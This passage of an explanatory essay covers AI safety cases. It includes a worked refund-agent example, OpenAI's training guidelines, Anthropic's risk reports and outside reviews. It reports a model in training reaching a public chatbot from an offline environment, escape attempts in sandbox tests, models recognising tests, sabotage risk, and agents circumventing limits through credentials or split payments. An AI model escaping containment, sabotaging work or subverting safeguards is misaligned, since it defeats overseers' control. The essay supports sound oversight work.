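Insurance protects the firm from an unexpectedly bad month, but it doesn't reduce the average cost of a bad refund, because to stay in business an insurer has to charge at least as much as it expects to pay out. An insured firm could base its decision on the expected failure rate instead of the upper bound, which under a uniform prior reduces the requirement from 276 clean cases to about 90. But the insurer then carries the uncertainty and may ask for a longer trial. A policy that covers only the firm also doesn't help customers whose data the agent exposes.

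The firm must not count a safeguard's benefit twice. If the comparison with order records was running during the trial, and the firm counted only bad refunds that got past it, the trial's failure rate already reflects that benefit. The table applies only to the agent's raw failure rate.

### A safety case for the refund agent

Suppose the firm wants the agent to spend six months paying undisputed claims in store credit, up to $1,000 per order, while employees review a random 10%. This saves $4.50 a case compared with reviewing everything. The safety case's main claim is that, with 90% confidence, the firm will lose less than $4.50 a case to bad refunds. The safety case has four premises.

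*The agent cannot pay more than $1,000 on one order.* The payment system enforces the limit outside the agent, and it rejected every larger payment that testers tried. One defeater is that the agent could split a large refund into smaller payments, so the system applies the limit to the total paid on each order. Another is that the agent might find an employee's credential and use it to raise the limit. The firm removes such credentials from every system the agent can reach, and checks again whenever the agent gets a new tool.

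*A bad decision costs the firm $460 on average.* This figure comes from the table above, with every bad refund counted at the full $1,000. The estimate that comparing claims with order records would block half of bad refunds is based on old claims. The defeater is that fraudsters may learn to forge better orders. The firm replies that the main claim doesn't depend on this comparison, as the figures for the next premise show.

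*The agent makes a bad decision in fewer than 0.45% of cases.* Reviewers found no bad decisions in 1,000 trial cases. They caught 40 of 50 planted ones, so they probably catch at least 68% of bad decisions. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 0.44%, and the average loss is at most about $2 a case. If the order comparison stopped working and the firm recovered no money, the average loss would still be at most $4.40 a case.

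The defeater for this premise is that the trial may have covered a quiet month, with few of the returns that follow Christmas. To address this, the firm also tested the agent on old claims from January. It also spent about $3,600 running 724 more cases than the table requires, so the failure rate could double before the average loss reached $4.50.

*No other harm is serious enough to change the decision.* The firm has listed other possible harms, such as exposing a customer's data or paying one customer's refund to another, and has tested the controls against each. The defeater is that the list may be incomplete. The firm asks someone from outside the project to write a separate list before reading the first one, then compares the two. A named manager has to accept the doubt that remains.

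Writing the case out shows that the firm should spend more time trying to break the payment limit than refining its estimate of how much credit it can recover. The conclusion holds even if the second premise fails completely. But if the payment limit fails and bad refunds cost $10,000 again, the average loss could reach $20 a case even with the other safeguards working.

The 90% confidence covers only the failure rate and the reviewers' catch rate. Nobody has a comparable figure for whether the list of harms is complete. The safety case lapses after six months, or earlier if one of its premises fails. For example, if reviewers catch fewer than 40 of the next 50 planted refunds, the third premise no longer has enough support, and the agent returns to full review.

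### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which propose requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. A week earlier, a model in training had reached a public chatbot from an environment that should have been offline. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

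The technical guidelines cover the model's behavior, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether models recognize tests and set levels of recognition at which training must stop. Developers should also keep unalterable records of agents' actions. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to models already in use inside or outside the company.

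Several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should each be able to veto a run. Managers responsible for a run should also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically. That rule might not have helped in the September incident, when a person looked at the alert promptly but the run continued for hours. A rule that paused the run until someone cleared it would cover delays both in acknowledging an alert and in acting on it.

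OpenAI had made safety cases part of its process by November. It says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, and that these requirements slow its releases. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Without seeing the cases, outsiders can't tell how much evidence OpenAI requires or whether it has ever stopped a run because of a weak argument.

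### Anthropic's risk reports

With each major model, most AI companies publish a *system card* or model card that describes the model and its test results. The results don't amount to a safety case unless the company also explains why those results make the model acceptable to use. Escape attempts in 1.5% of test runs might be tolerable if the model can't break out of the sandbox, but alarming if the sandbox has a known weakness.

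Anthropic's risk reports are closer to a safety case because they argue for a conclusion about the overall risk. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic examined whether its models might sabotage the company's work in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. METR reviewed the pilot report and, in March 2026, a later report on Claude Opus 4.6.

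The report's rating of "very low" is easy to understand but hard to compare with a threshold. Two readers could take it to mean 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, both agree with the report, and still disagree about whether to deploy the model. The argument behind the rating is more useful, because a reviewer can dispute one premise and explain how much that changes the conclusion.

### Bias and outside review

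People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and they can find evidence for approval without looking very hard for evidence against it. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown successfully for 30 years, which made them less likely to find the fault.

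To counter this bias, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues set out to show that DeepMind's model was *not* safe to deploy. Each reviewer looked for problems alone before the group discussed them and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the main parts of DeepMind's case. In one, they argue that tests of a model are never enough without evidence about the organization that builds and supervises it, such as whether the organization follows its own procedures.

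The reviewers objected that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they chose their own thresholds, including losses above $1 billion. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case in any decision or published it only as research. Some of these gaps are easier to excuse if it was only research. The reviewers praise DeepMind for taking the risk of publishing enough for outsiders to criticize.

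The review took six people one day a week for three months, or about four person-months. That is slow compared with the pace of releases. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after launching the model that Astra would have replaced, as thezvi notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The same six people working full time could have finished in about three weeks. The reviewers also say that closer contact with DeepMind would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing information.

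A related problem is that the company that writes the safety case also profits from approval. Giving senior staff vetoes helps, but under OpenAI's guidelines, everyone who holds one works for OpenAI. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to ordinary technical staff.

OpenAI has since brought in outsiders. On November 16 it signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine models during training and internal use. As thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo will spend four months testing four claims:

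- Training gave the models no incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behavior.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims suit outside review because evidence could refute each one separately. One confirmed attempt during internal use would refute the third. The fourth matters most, because if OpenAI can't detect such reasoning, finding no attempts is much weaker evidence that none occurred.

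Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi considers the four organizations good choices but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. Under these terms, OpenAI controls much of the evidence, though readers should at least learn where the gaps are.

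### Unquantified confidence

Even an honest safety case may leave it unclear how confident anyone should be in it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) took an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks and tried to assign probabilities to its parts. They found this difficult, but the attempt revealed ways to improve the case. They propose ranking defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) so that developers investigate the most important first.

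They also propose using language models to estimate confidence through the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's. Others can repeat this procedure and inspect every step. But models with similar training may share mistaken assumptions, in which case their agreement would not make the estimate more accurate.

The outside review of DeepMind's safety case used verbal ratings, such as "weak confirmation", instead of probabilities. The reviewers thought probabilities would be too subjective. Many of the tests also overlapped, so multiplying their probabilities as if the tests were independent would have made the evidence seem stronger than it was.

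A claim that harm is very unlikely is especially vulnerable to a mistake in the argument for it. Suppose the RobotCorp case has a 1% chance of containing a serious error, and that the agent would certainly cause harm if there were such an error. The overall chance of harm would be just over 1%, about 100 times the claimed limit of 1 in 10,000. This is the worst case, since a flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion, but the claimed limit is credible only if the argument is extremely reliable.

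thezvi doubts that any list of safeguards could provide that assurance for a sufficiently advanced model. He thinks that OpenAI's guidelines would greatly improve current practice, but that completing every item would still not add up to an adequate safety case. He also wants an attempt at misaligned action to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This would give a company much more evidence about the model's behavior, and would prevent a strong sandbox from making the model itself look safe.

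David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, raised a broader objection when he left the company. According to Asianet Newsable, he argued that learning from failures after release "guarantees periodic failures", and that AI companies need layers of protection like those of a nuclear plant. Writing a safety case before a training run is a step toward such protection, but only if the company is willing to stop the run when the case is inadequate.

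### Keeping a safety case up to date

A safety case that is sound when a firm writes it can be wrong a month later. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) covers models that the company has released and, for some risks, models it uses internally. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under European rules, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes what a model can do or a new integration raises the risk.

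The second requirement matters more, because a company may release several models in six months. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card shows the weakness of relying on a schedule. According to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, Google assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will stay below the corresponding danger level. An unexpectedly large improvement would make that assumption false, and it might not be discovered until the next test.

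Dependency records like those Shajari proposes would show the refund firm which premises to recheck after an unscheduled change. Replacing the agent's model would mean rechecking the third premise, and adding a tool would mean rechecking both the first and the third.

### Safety cases and numerical gates

A fixed gate is quicker to apply. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a common form, in which a developer delays a model that has a certain capability until certain protections are in place. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. The commitment is also public, and it is hard to reinterpret later if the test for the capability is clear.

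However, the number in a gate needs a reason. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, criticized AI companies' early frameworks for setting quantitative thresholds without rigorous justification. A safety case can provide that justification. For example, the refund case derives its trial length from the cost of a failure and the strength of the safeguards.

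A firm can also abuse the flexibility that allows this. If its agent fails the trial, the firm could add an insurance policy to the safety case and declare the same trial record sufficient. The insurance might help, but the firm should then run a new trial under the revised case. A firm can combine the two methods by fixing the premises and thresholds before the trial and using the numerical gate as evidence for one premise.

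Cost also affects the choice. A review as long as the one DeepMind's case received would cost $40,000 at $10,000 per person-month, nearly as much as the refund firm saves in a month by reviewing only a 10% sample. The short case above would take far less work, and the firm could reuse most of it for a later extension.

Suppose the firm later wants to raise the payment limit to $2,000, and its gate requires only 1,000 clean cases. The existing record meets that requirement, and the average loss would be at most about $4.05 a case, below the $4.50 that the firm saves. But if fraudsters then learned to defeat the comparison with order records, the loss could rise to about $8 a case. The firm could have survived that failure under the old limit, but under the new one it needs either a longer trial or better evidence that the comparison will keep working.
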